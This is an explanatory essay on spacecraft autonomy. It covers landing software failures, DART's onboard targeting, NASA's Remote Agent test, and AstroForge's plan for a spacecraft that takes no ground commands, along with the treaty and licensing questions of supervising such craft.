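The software stored a false touchdown and never erased it. At 40 meters, it began to act on the legs' signals. It first checked for faulty sensors, but the jolt was long over and the sensors read correctly. The software then shut down the engines because of the stored touchdown. The lander would have been descending at 13 meters per second and would have hit the ground about 2.3 seconds later at about 22 meters per second. A signal takes longer than that to travel to the Moon and back, so even controllers only as far away as the Moon could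 not have restarted the engines in time.

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls this the probable cause. The investigators had little doubt, but they could not rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent. The project had left out the necessary radio equipment to save money. The investigators considered that decision defensible for a single mission but not for a series, since the next team could learn little from the crash.

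The system requirements stated that the software must not use the leg sensors' data until shortly before landing. Someone left this out of the requirements given to the programmers, so nobody tested for it. In June 1998, a test that unfolded the legs while the landing software ran could have exposed the error, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but according to JPL, they did not unfold the legs again. An engineer found the fault only after the lander was lost. While testing the next lander, he pressed a simulated touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down later.

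### The Moon, where the delay is short

Moon landers also fly themselves, despite the short signal delay. Apollo's landers did so for most of the descent, even though the crew on board could steer without a signal delay. NASA (1966) planned for the guidance computer to control almost the entire descent while the astronauts monitored it. A descent requires continuous corrections to speed, tilt and thrust, and a person making them all would have little attention left for anything else. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong took over the steering only in the last few minutes, to fly past a field of boulders, while Buzz Aldrin read out the altitude and speed.

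In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander because the software rejected a correct altitude measurement. The lander passed over the rim of a crater, and the ground below it dropped by about three kilometers. Its altitude sensor reported the change, but the software treated the reading as a fault and relied on its own estimate. The lander slowed for touchdown while still about five kilometers up and descended gently until its propellant ran out. The company had changed the landing site late in the design, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

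Schiaparelli's designers had trusted the motion sensor over the radar, and ispace's software likewise prioritized its own estimate over the altitude sensor. In both cases people had decided in advance which source to rely on if the two disagreed, and they chose wrongly. One check that Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry recommended would reject an altitude that changes impossibly fast. It would have caught Schiaparelli's error, but a similar check caused the loss of Hakuto-R because the engineers had underestimated how fast the measured altitude could change over a crater.

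After its propellant ran out, Hakuto-R would have taken about 79 seconds to fall five kilometers in the Moon's gravity. That was long enough for 30 signal round trips, but no command could have saved the lander with its tanks empty. Controllers would have had to notice the error earlier and override the software while telemetry showed an altitude near zero.

Athena, the lander on Intuitive Machines' IM-2 mission, ended up on its side in a crater near the Moon's south pole in March 2025. The company blamed noisy readings from the laser altimeter, long shadows that confused the cameras, and craters that looked different from low altitude than in the orbital pictures. Perseverance had also used camera images to navigate, but it landed in mid-afternoon, with the Sun well above the horizon. In June 2025, ispace lost a second lander because its laser rangefinder delivered valid measurements too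 late for the lander to slow down.

Firefly Aerospace landed its Blue Ghost spacecraft upright on a lunar plain four days before Athena fell over. The signal delay prevents anyone on Earth from steering a lander by hand, but it was the same for both spacecraft and does not explain why some landers failed and others succeeded. The failed landers had bad altitude measurements or rejected good ones, and a person on board would still have needed to know the altitude.

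### Before the descent begins

A lunar lander can usually wait in orbit while people deal with a problem. In February 2024, shortly before Intuitive Machines' first lander was due to land, engineers discovered that its laser rangefinders could not fire because nobody had disabled a safety switch before launch. They postponed the descent by one orbit, about two hours, which gave them time to write and send software to use an experimental NASA instrument instead, but not to test it properly. The landing computer never used the instrument's measurements, and the lander came down too fast and tipped over.

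Perseverance and Mars Polar Lander flew straight into the atmosphere from interplanetary space, so their controllers could adjust the course on the way but could not postpone the arrival. Launching such a mission therefore largely commits it to landing. Launch opportunities come only every 26 months, which pressures teams to accept unfinished work. Schiaparelli's managers gave up backup electronics for lack of money, and the inquiry found that the rush to meet the launch date then encouraged shortcuts in how the software handled failures.

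People can still correct software during the flight. After NASA lost another Mars probe weeks before Mars Polar Lander arrived, JPL assigned more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They listed a false touchdown signal among the dangers, but had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software and its tests. For the next lander, programmers fixed the fault with one line of code that erased the stored signal. The team could probably have sent the same line to Mars Polar Lander during its 11-month flight if anyone had repeated the leg test.

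## DART: a spacecraft that found and struck its own target

On September 26, 2022, software on NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) steered the spacecraft at full speed into Dimorphos, an asteroid moon about 151 meters across that orbits the larger asteroid Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. NASA wanted to measure how far a collision could push an asteroid, in case astronomers ever find one heading toward Earth.

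The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which also operated New Horizons, built DART and ran the mission. NASA chose this pair of asteroids because telescopes on Earth could measure the push by timing the moon's orbit before and after the impact. Gizmodo's *What to Expect If NASA's DART Spacecraft Misses the Asteroid* put the spacecraft's speed at 6.7 kilometers per second, but Daly, Ernst and colleagues (2023), in *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*, calculated 6.14 from the flight data. According to Gizmodo, a signal took 38 seconds to reach DART, so the spacecraft travelled 467 kilometers at the calculated speed during a 76-second round trip.

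### From one point of light to two

DART's camera first detected the asteroids 61 days before impact, as a single faint point. In the last month it photographed them every five hours, and navigators on Earth used the pictures to correct the spacecraft's course. Their final correction, a day before impact, aimed DART at Didymos, because the camera could not yet make out Dimorphos.

An onboard program called SMART Nav took over DART's steering four hours and five minutes before impact, about 90,000 kilometers from the target. Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the handover as a simple switch in *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*. The spacecraft's control system carried out maneuvers commanded by SMART Nav exactly as it had carried out those commanded from Earth.

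Rehm explains in *SMART Nav* that the camera took a picture every second and the software searched each one for the asteroids. The software kept the pixels brighter than a threshold, joined neighboring ones into "blobs" and calculated the center of each. A blob that reappeared in picture after picture became a track. The program then chose a track to aim for, predicted how far DART would miss it, and worked out whether a correction was worth the propellant.

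For nearly three hours, SMART Nav could not detect Dimorphos. It first detected the moon 73 minutes before impact. Five minutes later, Didymos appeared eight pixels wide and Dimorphos two, according to Adams, Smith and colleagues (2023) in *DART Mission*. SMART Nav began to steer toward Dimorphos 50 minutes before impact.

Chen, Jensenius and colleagues report in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav* that SMART Nav made no maneuvers before the switch, although Daly and colleagues write that it had steered toward Didymos until then "by design". Only about 14 percent of the Chen team's simulated flights had no maneuvers in that period, and the lack of them on the real flight suggests that the last correction from Earth was very accurate. After the switch, DART maneuvered for 29 of the next 47 minutes. It then coasted for the last two and a half minutes, because firing the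 thrusters shook its long solar panels and would have blurred the final pictures.

### Telling the moon from its neighbor

The basic rule was to pick the smaller of the two blobs. Simulations showed several ways this rule could fail. A shadow across Didymos could split its image in two, and the program could mistake one half for the moon. Didymos might also have had an undiscovered second companion smaller than Dimorphos.

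SMART Nav therefore accepted only tracks inside a limited region of the picture. This region was based at first on the predicted positions of the two asteroids, and then on the program's own estimate of Dimorphos's position once it had a precise lock on the moon. Half of Didymos, or a companion much farther out, would normally fall outside the region.

People provided much of this protection by working out Dimorphos's orbit from years of telescope observations. SMART Nav only had to identify which of a few bright spots was where Dimorphos should be, not recognize an asteroid as such.

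### Rehearsals on Earth and in flight

By the time DART launched, APL had simulated the last four hours of the flight 10,000 to 20,000 times. Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like, so engineers varied how much light the simulated asteroids reflected and gave them many shapes, including a dog bone and a rubber duck. Early versions of the software often missed. Usually all the runs in a batch hit or all of them missed, regardless of the asteroid's appearance, so the early failures probably had more to do with the software than with the target.

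During the flight, engineers tested the software on Jupiter and its moon Europa. Distinguishing Europa from Jupiter as the moon came out from behind the planet was much like distinguishing Dimorphos from Didymos. After each flight test, the team updated the simulation, ran it again and adjusted the settings (Chen, Jensenius and colleagues, 2023, *SMART Nav*).

Flight tests also revealed a fault in the way DART measured direction. SMART Nav used a principle sailors know: if another ship stays in the same direction while it comes closer, the two will collide. The program measured the direction to Dimorphos against the stars. If that direction changes at a rate ω, in radians per second, DART will miss by

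M = ω · v · t²

where v is the speed of approach and t is the time left. Suppose DART is heading for the center of Didymos 50 minutes before impact, so that it would miss the center of Dimorphos by 1,180 meters. The direction to Dimorphos then shifts by only about one camera pixel every four minutes. If the camera slowly tilted by the same amount relative to the sensor that tracked the stars, SMART Nav would calculate a miss of more than a kilometer that did not exist.

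Richman and colleagues found that the alignment between the two instruments swung back and forth every 30 minutes, as nearby heaters switched on and off and warped the panel holding the instruments. Engineers steadied the alignment by reprogramming the heaters to switch much faster. More simulations would not have revealed the problem unless someone had thought to include the heaters, just as more runs could not expose the faulty parachute model used for Schiaparelli.

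### What people could still change

People were on the loop during the approach, watching the pictures, and had prepared for 21 contingencies. Foust's *Applied planetary science* gives examples such as adjusting the camera or telling the computer to switch targets if it confused the two asteroids. The last contingency was a complete miss, after which the team would have saved the data and propellant and looked for another asteroid to hit.

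The time available for a correction depended mainly on DART's weak thrusters, which could accelerate it sideways at only about one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, or 0.00098 meters per second squared. Call this acceleration a. If the thrusters fired continuously from t seconds before impact until steering ended at 150 seconds, they could move the point of impact by

d = a · (t² − 150²) / 2

The spacecraft had to start correcting a wrong choice of asteroid no later than about 26 minutes before impact, because its aim had to move 1,180 meters, from the center of Didymos to the center of Dimorphos. The last column of the table shows how much time people had left to decide at each stage, after subtracting the signal's round trip.

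| Time before impact | Distance | Event | Time to correct a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h 5 min | 90,000 km | SMART Nav takes over | 3 h 38 min |
| 73 min | 27,000 km | It detects Dimorphos | 46 min |
| 50 min | 18,000 km | It steers toward Dimorphos | 23 min |
| 30 min | 11,000 km | The team holds its final "go" poll | 3 min |
| 2.5 min | 930 km | Steering ends | None |

The first hours were of little use for checking the target because the pictures did not yet show Dimorphos. Once they did, controllers on the ground had 46 minutes to notice a mistake and send the command to switch. FOX Weather's *Loss of signal* reports that the team held a poll about 30 minutes before impact and confirmed that all systems were "go". By then, it was almost too late to send that command.

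Accounts differ on when people could no longer intervene. Rehm wrote before launch that the team could take control until the last half hour, while Foust reports that the window for last-minute commands closed only in the final minutes. Both can be right if they refer to different commands. Half an hour before impact was close to the latest time DART could switch to the other asteroid, but it could make smaller corrections later. If the thrusters started firing four and a half minutes before impact, they could still move the impact point by 25 meters. SpaceNews reported that nobody could change DART's path in the final two minutes.

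The team planned to act only if something threatened the mission, and it used none of its 21 contingency plans. Elena Adams, the mission's systems engineer, called this "kind of disappointing" in *Terror and joy* (2022).

In an early design study, Atchison explains that DART needed autonomy because its speed, the small target and the round-trip signal delay together left too little processing time for people in the loop. The round trip took up only 76 seconds of the period in which Dimorphos was visible, but people needed much longer to process pictures, agree on a maneuver and check the commands. This explains the need for autonomy better than Rehm's comparison of the signal delay with DART's speed of more than 200 miles a minute, because most of that motion was straight ahead and easy to predict.

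A computer on Earth might have done the same calculations quickly enough to steer DART, though probably less accurately. That would have removed the human delay, but the mission would still have depended on an unbroken radio link in its last hour.

### The impact

DART hit within 25 meters of the center of Dimorphos and within 2 meters of the center of the sunlit area its camera could see. SMART Nav aimed for the middle of that area, so most of the 25-meter offset came from the shadow on Dimorphos rather than steering error.

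Before the impact, Dimorphos circled Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes. The impact shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one minute, according to *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023). NASA had required a change of at least 73 seconds.

Much of the push came from debris. DART had a mass of 579 kilograms, and Dimorphos has an estimated mass of 4.3 billion. If DART had simply stuck to the moon, it would have changed the moon's speed by about

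579 × 6,145 / 4,300,000,000 = 0.0008 meters per second

or 0.8 millimeters per second. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* reports a change of 2.7 millimeters per second along the orbit. Rock thrown out by the impact pushed the moon the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Exactly how much the debris added remains uncertain because nobody has measured the moon's mass directly.

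### Later missions

The European Space Agency's Hera probe, launched in October 2024, is meant to make that measurement. Its planners expected it to reach Didymos around the end of 2026. Like DART, Hera uses pictures to find its position, but it has to fly near the asteroids without hitting them. *Convolutional Neural Network Based Autonomous Navigation of Hera Mission Around Didymos* (Kaluthantrige, 2024) describes a navigation system that adds a laser altimeter and a thermal camera, which helps when shadows make ordinary pictures hard to interpret. Hera also carries a small satellite called Milani. According to Pugliatti, Franzese and colleagues, Milani's software groups bright pixels into blobs and tells Didymos from its moon, as DART's did.

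NASA's Lucy probe tracked the asteroid Donaldjohanson on its own during a flyby in April 2025. Lucy used the tracking to keep its instruments pointed at the asteroid, not to change course, so a mistake would have led to lost pictures rather than a collision.

*Autonomous Exploration of Small Bodies Toward Greater Autonomy for Deep Space Missions* finds that missions to asteroids and comets have let software act alone only for short periods, with people supervising closely before and after. They did this when people on Earth could not do the job or when a wrong decision carried little risk. Both reasons applied to DART's last hour, because the task was demanding for people on Earth and failure would have harmed nobody.

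### The comparison with a weapon

APL also works on missiles, and *The Future of Planetary Defense Begins with DART* (Adams, Daly and colleagues, 2021) traces some of SMART Nav's algorithms to the laboratory's Air and Missile Defense Sector. The warhead of the US Navy's SM-3 interceptor is a close military counterpart. Gearhart describes how it separates from the missile near the end of the flight, then uses an infrared sensor to find, track and hit its target. Like DART, it relies on the force of impact rather than explosives. In February 2008 the Navy used an SM-3 to destroy a failing American satellite.

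An APL engineer told Rehm that the equations for hitting an asteroid look much like those for shooting down an object in the sky. A missile turns far more sharply and usually reaches its target sooner, but an armed spacecraft could use guidance like DART's. The larger differences are in the target and its surroundings.

People had chosen Dimorphos years before launch, and nothing that happened during the flight could make it an unlawful or mistaken target. Commanders could also give an armed spacecraft one named satellite to attack, but the satellite's owner might start using it for something else, or the war might end while the spacecraft was out of contact. If commanders instead authorized attacks on a kind of object, such as anything that came within a certain distance, the software would have to decide what counted as a target, which SMART Nav never had to do. The people ordering the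 attack would also have legal duties that do not arise with an asteroid.

Besides its target, Dimorphos, the only objects near DART were Didymos and a small Italian satellite that DART had released two weeks earlier to photograph the impact. If SMART Nav had chosen Didymos, NASA would have lost an experiment. An armed spacecraft near Earth or the Moon could endanger other satellites and sometimes astronauts, and fragments from a destroyed satellite could strike some of them later. Farther out, its target might be as isolated as Dimorphos, but its commanders could not assume that it always would be.

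Nobody was trying to deceive DART either. Shadows can confuse software, but an opponent can also adapt to its rules, by releasing a decoy near where the software expects its target or moving the real satellite out of that region. Engineers could design software to look for such tricks, but they could not rehearse the real encounter as closely as they had with Jupiter and Europa, because the opponent would try to surprise them. DART's accuracy is good evidence that software can steer into an object people have already identified, but very little evidence of how well it could identify a disguised one.

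DART also sent pictures to Earth every second, and its operators had continuous antenna coverage, so they could have corrected a wrong choice of asteroid until about 27 minutes before impact. If the spacecraft were armed, an opponent would have reason to jam that link. The spacecraft would then have to follow the last instructions it had received, even if its commanders had since learned that the target was wrong.

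## AstroForge: a planned spacecraft that would take no commands from Earth

AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to give up control of a spacecraft by choice, whereas commanders of an armed spacecraft could lose contact with it through jamming. After AstroForge's Autonomy-1 craft separates from the rocket in 2027, nobody on Earth would send it commands. NASA tried something similar for about a day in May 1999, with a program called Remote Agent.

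### The Remote Agent test

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One was Remote Agent, software written by engineers at JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center. Operators gave it goals, such as running the engine for a certain time or photographing an asteroid, instead of a command sequence.

A planner turned these goals into a schedule that stayed within limits on power and time and kept incompatible activities apart. For example, the probe could not aim its camera at an asteroid while its engine had to point another way. The planner left start and end times flexible, so a small delay did not ruin the schedule. An executive then broke each activity into detailed commands, sent them at the right moment and checked that they had worked. If an activity failed and the executive had no other way to complete it, the executive requested a new schedule from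 the planner.

A diagnosis module called Livingstone contained a model of how each of the probe's components behaves when it works and after various failures, and what the sensors should show in each case. Livingstone compared many readings at once and looked for the most likely set of failures that would explain them all, whereas conventional fault protection mostly compares single readings with thresholds.

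Suppose a sensor shows that a camera is off, but the camera appears to be drawing power and sending pictures. One failure, in the sensor, would explain this. If the camera were off, both the power reading and the pictures would have to be wrong. If each failure has a one in a thousand chance and they are independent, the sensor failure is a thousand times more likely than both of the others together. The software should therefore ignore the sensor and leave the camera as it is.

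Engineers tested the three parts together by simulating a camera that would not switch off, an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, a sensor that gave false readings and a thruster that was stuck shut. Remote Agent planned around the camera, reset the electronics unit, ignored the sensor and switched to a steering method that did not need the thruster.

It also had a real failure on May 18, the second day of the first run, when Remote Agent did not switch off the probe's engine at the time its own schedule required. Controllers noticed this in the probe's data, concluded that part of the program had stopped, and returned the probe to its ordinary software.

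Two tasks in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. One task would check whether something had changed and, if not, go to sleep until a signal woke it. If the signal came between the check and the sleep, the task missed it and went to sleep anyway. The programmers had left out a lock that would have prevented this.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes such an error. If one wait in 10,000 goes wrong, a test campaign with a thousand waits has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault. Engineers can instead have a computer check every possible order of events in a simplified model of the program. Researchers at Ames had done this for part of the executive in 1997 and found five errors, including one of the same kind as the deadlock, but they had not checked the part that failed in flight.

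Livingstone could not help because it modelled the probe's hardware, not the program it was part of. People on Earth found the cause and wrote a correction, but decided not to send it because the deadlock was unlikely to happen again and a hasty change could have introduced new errors. On May 21 they restarted Remote Agent for a shorter run, in which it completed the test's remaining goals.

### Why few missions adopted it

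Frost (2011) wrote in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* that Deep Space 1 ran by itself for 29 hours. Frost, who worked at Ames, recalled that specialists had expected such software to spread quickly but conceded that it had not. He also wrote that autonomous systems had succeeded whenever missions used them, which is too favorable a description of the Deep Space 1 test because people had to stop and restart it.

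Frost reported that mission managers most often wanted to know how they could be sure the software would avoid unintended behavior. The deadlock was an example of such behavior. To be worth the risk, autonomy has to prevent enough mission-ending failures to make up for the errors it might add. It is also hard to justify in a budget, because the cost of writing and testing the code is easy to see, while much of the benefit comes from avoiding failures and hiring fewer operators. Frost added that NASA no longer had a long-term strategy for testing autonomy in flight.

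Parts of the approach did come into regular use. NASA's Earth Observing 1 satellite carried a successor to Livingstone and software that chose what to photograph. In 2004 the satellite detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, scheduled another observation and recorded the eruption. Signal delay hardly mattered because the satellite was orbiting Earth, but the software saved the hours or days people would have needed to examine the pictures and plan new ones.

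### Losing contact with Odin

AstroForge also had trouble reaching a spacecraft close to Earth. Its Odin probe launched on February 26, 2025, on the same rocket as the Athena lunar lander, to fly past an asteroid the company believed was metallic. AstroForge built the probe in under ten months for about $3.5 million. In *Odin't*, the company's own account, Snowden calls this roughly 7 percent of the $95 million that NASA's Lunar Trailblazer spacecraft cost, but it is 3.7 percent. Lunar Trailblazer flew on the same rocket and also failed within a day of separation, despite its larger budget.

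AstroForge knew of several weaknesses before launch and gave Odin a 30 percent chance of success. Tests had shown that the solar panels might have trouble unfolding, and without them the battery would last only about two and a half hours. The transmitter's power amplifier was off by default, so the team had to send a command before Odin could transmit at full strength.

German radio amateurs picked up the first sign of Odin, a faint signal, about seven hours after launch. A second signal followed at about 15 hours. AstroForge reported that it had commanded the amplifier to turn on and briefly had two-way communication at a distance of about 200,000 kilometers. A round trip at that distance takes a signal 1.3 seconds. If the solar panels had failed to open, the team would have had two and a half hours to respond, thousands of times longer than the signal delay, but it heard nothing from the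 spacecraft for the first seven hours.

In *Ground Communications*, AstroForge's chief executive, Gialich (2025), blames much of this on the ground network. The company considered NASA's Deep Space Network too busy, too expensive and too slow to arrange, so it rented time on ten antennas in six countries through five companies. Half the sites used AstroForge's radios and the rest used someone else's, which made mistakes in the settings more likely.

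Large antennas also have to point very accurately. The width of a dish's beam, in degrees, is roughly

θ = 70 · λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the dish. At Odin's frequency of about 2.1 gigahertz, the wavelength is 14 centimeters. A 15-meter dish then has a beam about 0.65 degrees wide and a 32-meter dish one of about 0.3 degrees. Gialich describes the smaller dish's beam as half the width of the Moon, but the Moon is only about half a degree across, so the beam is slightly wider than the Moon. The largest dish's beam is narrower than the Moon. A larger dish can hear a weaker signal, but its operators need a better estimate of where the spacecraft is, and AstroForge's estimate got worse with each day of silence.

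The table lists the main problems Gialich describes. The last column covers whether each one would also have occurred on a mission that receives signals from its spacecraft but never sends commands.

| Ground station | What went wrong | Would a mission that only listens avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Azores, 15 m | The transmitter's amplifier burned out less than a day before launch, with no spare | Yes |
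| Australia, 5 m | Wrong settings blocked all communication for at least 45 minutes | No |
| India, 18 m | A new cell phone tower drowned out weak signals | No |
| India, 32 m | A test transmission would not switch off and spoiled the session | Probably |
| Kentucky | US rules did not allow it to transmit | Yes |
| Kentucky | The receiver lacked an amplifier | No |

Giving up commands would therefore have avoided about half of these problems. The company would still have needed large, sensitive antennas to find out what had happened, but it would have had more to choose from, because some stations can receive but may not transmit, and amateurs can help.

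The faults in Australia and Kentucky also show a limit of testing. These appear to have been the two sites where AstroForge had tested a complete replica of Odin's radio and software. It had not tested the Kentucky site's reception with a spacecraft in flight, and such a test later exposed the missing amplifier.

Odin probably did not need artificial intelligence. Snowden lists simpler remedies, such as having the spacecraft automatically send a steady beacon when it starts up and having at least two ground stations in view at that moment. The company's leading theory is that the solar panels did not fully open. Odin already had a safe mode in which it would have tried to open them and turn toward the Sun. If the panels had jammed, better software might have saved some power but could not have freed them.

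### Solo and its first trials

In September 2026 AstroForge announced Solo, its system for running a spacecraft without operators. Its lowest layer is conventional flight software that follows fixed rules based on physics. The layer above contains trained models of the spacecraft's subsystems. Another layer monitors almost 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what to do next, according to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*. This is the company's own description, given before Solo had flown.

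Even if each sensor produced only one false anomaly in ten years, 2,500 sensors would produce about five a week. On an ordinary mission, an engineer can look at a strange reading and dismiss it. Solo would have to dismiss nearly all the false anomalies itself without missing a real failure. Comparing readings from different sensors helps, as it did for Livingstone, because a real failure usually affects several sensors in a consistent way.

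Engineers wrote Livingstone's model by hand, so they could inspect its assumptions about each component. A trained model learns what is normal from examples, and AstroForge has few from space, since Odin returned almost no data. The company can train on simulations and ground tests, but those would contain only the failures that its engineers thought of or encountered. AstroForge (2026) lists an Nvidia Jetson, a commercial computer, for the spacecraft it planned to launch in late 2026. The commercial processor that Perseverance uses to find its position developed unreliable memory, and engineers on Earth had to write software to work around it. Engineers could not send such a fix to a spacecraft that takes no commands.

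AstroForge will first test Solo on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram craft that the company earlier called Vestri. ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft* reported that the company had finished assembling it by June 4, 2026, and that it would launch late that year with Intuitive Machines' next lunar lander. DeepSpace-2 is to fly past a metallic asteroid and may try to land on one. Solo will run in shadow mode, reading the sensors and proposing decisions that it cannot carry out, while engineers keep control.

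Shadow mode is a cheap and safe way to find obvious mistakes. However, if Solo proposes a different action from the engineers, the spacecraft follows the engineers, so nobody sees what Solo's choice would have done. Serious failures are also rare, so a smooth flight would give Solo little to diagnose. AstroForge could create simulated failures during the flight, as NASA did for Remote Agent.

Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt. If Solo makes n independent decisions without a mistake, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true error rate is below about

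3 / n

After 300 correct decisions, the error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in the next 300 decisions would be about 95 percent. A mistake might only mean a badly timed photograph, but it might also drain the battery, which could end the mission.

AstroForge plans to go from this trial to full onboard control with Autonomy-1 in 2027. JPL introduced Perseverance's scheduler in more steps, first having it run 30 minutes of dummy activities and only later letting it reorder real ones. JPL could also take back control, which AstroForge does not plan to do.

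### What Autonomy-1 would prove

Autonomy-1 is to launch on the first flight of Nova, a rocket being developed by the American company Stoke Space. It will operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. According to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026), the craft will stay in Earth orbit and send data in one direction only. Such a craft could have no command receiver, or one that its operators do not intend to use.

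AstroForge claims that Autonomy-1 will be the first mission to finish its work after separation "without a single command from the ground". Sputnik 1, the first satellite, already did this in October 1957. It had no command receiver and sent its signal until its batteries ran out about three weeks after launch, but it did not have to choose between actions. It would be more accurate to say that Autonomy-1 will be the first spacecraft to make complex decisions throughout its mission with no way for people to correct it. Engineers at AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, have already let a neural network control a small satellite's orientation without human intervention, but that was one task within a single orbit.

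Clubic quotes AstroForge's reasons for flying without commands from Earth: limited communications, expensive ground stations and the need for specialist teams, all of which become harder to manage as the number of spacecraft grows. Clubic gives the example of NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission to the asteroid Bennu, on which about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts. A company could not afford such a team for each of dozens of cheap probes. Signal delay cannot be the reason for flying without commands in Earth orbit.

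Light time would matter more on the later mining missions. DeepSpace-2's radio has a range of up to 20 million kilometers, and a signal takes two minutes and 13 seconds to travel that distance and back. This is too long to steer a landing from Earth but short enough for most other decisions. A mining company could let the software land the craft and still send a few commands a week. That would save most of the cost of operators and antennas while still allowing the company to repair the software.

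A spacecraft without a command link also loses information from Earth. Satellites usually cannot detect approaching debris in time to avoid it, so their operators rely on ground-based radars and telescopes to learn of the danger, then decide whether to move the satellite. Solo could not receive such a warning, however well its software made decisions.

### Treaty duties and liability

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of company activities by the appropriate country. AstroForge is an American company, so the United States would be responsible for authorizing and supervising its spacecraft.

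This wording was a compromise. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space activities for governments, and the United States wanted to allow private ones. The treaty does not define supervision or specify how a country should carry it out.

The treaty also makes countries liable for damage. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For damage in space, the launching state is liable only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. A country is a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.

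Suppose Autonomy-1 hit another satellite after a warning that its operators could have acted on if they had been able to send it a command. The other satellite's owner could argue that AstroForge was at fault for leaving out the receiver. AstroForge could answer that many small satellites have no engine and could not have moved either. The convention does not define fault, and governments have little experience in applying it. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one, Iridium 33, but neither government brought a claim under the convention.

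### Licenses and the radio off switch

No single US agency approves everything a private spacecraft does. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses its radio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch and reviews the payload for dangers to public safety, national security and the country's international obligations. A satellite that photographs Earth may also need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In August 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a process for missions that existing licenses do not cover well. An autonomous mining mission could be one of them.

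The FCC licensed the radio on AstroForge's Odin spacecraft on October 18, 2024, according to Snowden's *AstroForge Makes History*. Payload's *AstroForge Picks Up First Commercial Deep Space License* notes that the license was experimental. The company's chief executive called it the last approval the mission needed. A radio license can therefore be the decisive permission for a spacecraft, even though a radio regulator's main concern is interference.

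The most specific obstacle to a spacecraft without a receiver is an international radio rule. No. 22.1 of the Radio Regulations, a treaty under the International Telecommunication Union, requires spacecraft to carry devices that can stop their transmissions immediately by telecommand (a radio command from elsewhere) whenever the regulations demand it. A spacecraft without a receiver could not receive that command, even if a timer would eventually switch off its transmitter.

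US rules have been more flexible. The FCC's general satellite rules have long listed battery life, timers and ground commands as acceptable ways to end transmissions, but its simplified procedure for small satellites requires a ground command that can stop transmissions immediately. Holders of experimental licenses must also be able to stop transmitting if they cause interference. AstroForge might persuade the FCC to accept a timer under some of these rules, but that would not change the wording of No. 22.1.

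A timer gives weaker protection than a command. If a transmitter starts interfering with other spacecraft on the second day and its timer runs for a month, the interference could last four weeks. But a command fails if the receiver fails. In April 2010 the American communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands while its transmitters stayed on. It drifted past other satellites, and their operators had to work around its signals until its battery ran down in December and a reset restored control. A satellite would be safer with both a command receiver and a timer than with either alone.

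AstroForge could satisfy the rule by including a simple receiver that can only switch off the transmitter. If nobody used it, Autonomy-1 could still finish its mission without a command. This would resolve the radio problem but not the question of supervision, because turning off the radio does not stop a spacecraft from moving. Turning it off might even make supervision harder, since nobody would then receive the spacecraft's data.

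### Two readings of supervision

On one reading, Article VI requires a country, or a company under its direction, to keep the ability to intervene. The word "continuing" supports this reading, because the separate requirement of authorization already covers approval before launch. Circumstances can also change after launch, as when another satellite moves into the area, engineers discover a software error, or a government withdraws a license. A government that can only watch the spacecraft cannot enforce its decisions.

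This reading fails if it means the operator must always be able to intervene. Orion would have violated it behind the Moon, and every Mars rover would violate it at each solar conjunction. Governments also license small satellites without engines, whose orbits nobody can change. A more defensible version requires the operator to restore contact when physically possible and then be able to change what the craft does. Perseverance and the Voyagers meet that standard despite their signal delays. Autonomy-1 would not meet it without a receiver, despite being close to Earth.

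On the other reading, a country supervises the company rather than each movement of its spacecraft. It approves limits on what the craft may do, requires tests and reports, and can impose penalties or refuse the next license. Existing practice offers some support for this reading. In 2023 the FCC fined the television company DISH $150,000 for leaving a satellite in a lower orbit than it had promised. The FCC was still supervising the company after the satellite was no longer useful. Eurasia Review similarly argues that Article VI of the treaty does not require continuous joystick control from Earth or prescribe a particular design for autonomy.

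This reading has a weakness, since a penalty may come too late for whoever suffers the damage. Approval in advance is therefore more convincing when the limits do not depend on the software. A satellite with no engine, in an orbit low enough for air resistance to bring it down within a few years, cannot go far off course even if its software fails. But one wrong calculation could take a spacecraft with a powerful engine out of its approved region. AstroForge says the electric engine on DeepSpace-2 is designed to change the craft's speed by up to five kilometers per second in total. If a later spacecraft could maneuver that much and had no receiver, a government would have to rely on the software to keep it within the limits.

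Autonomy-1 will probably do little harm if it fails, which is a stronger argument for it than the claim that approval before launch can always replace intervention. A regulator could accept it as an experiment and still require a receiver on a mining craft that moves rock or approaches other people's equipment.

### Permissions that expire

The October 2026 article in Eurasia Review proposes combining approval in advance with later intervention. Before launch, an operator would declare which decisions the craft may make by itself, how engineers have tested exceptions, and when each permission expires or narrows. Space agencies and licensing authorities would require the same kinds of evidence, but countries and companies could keep their own control software.

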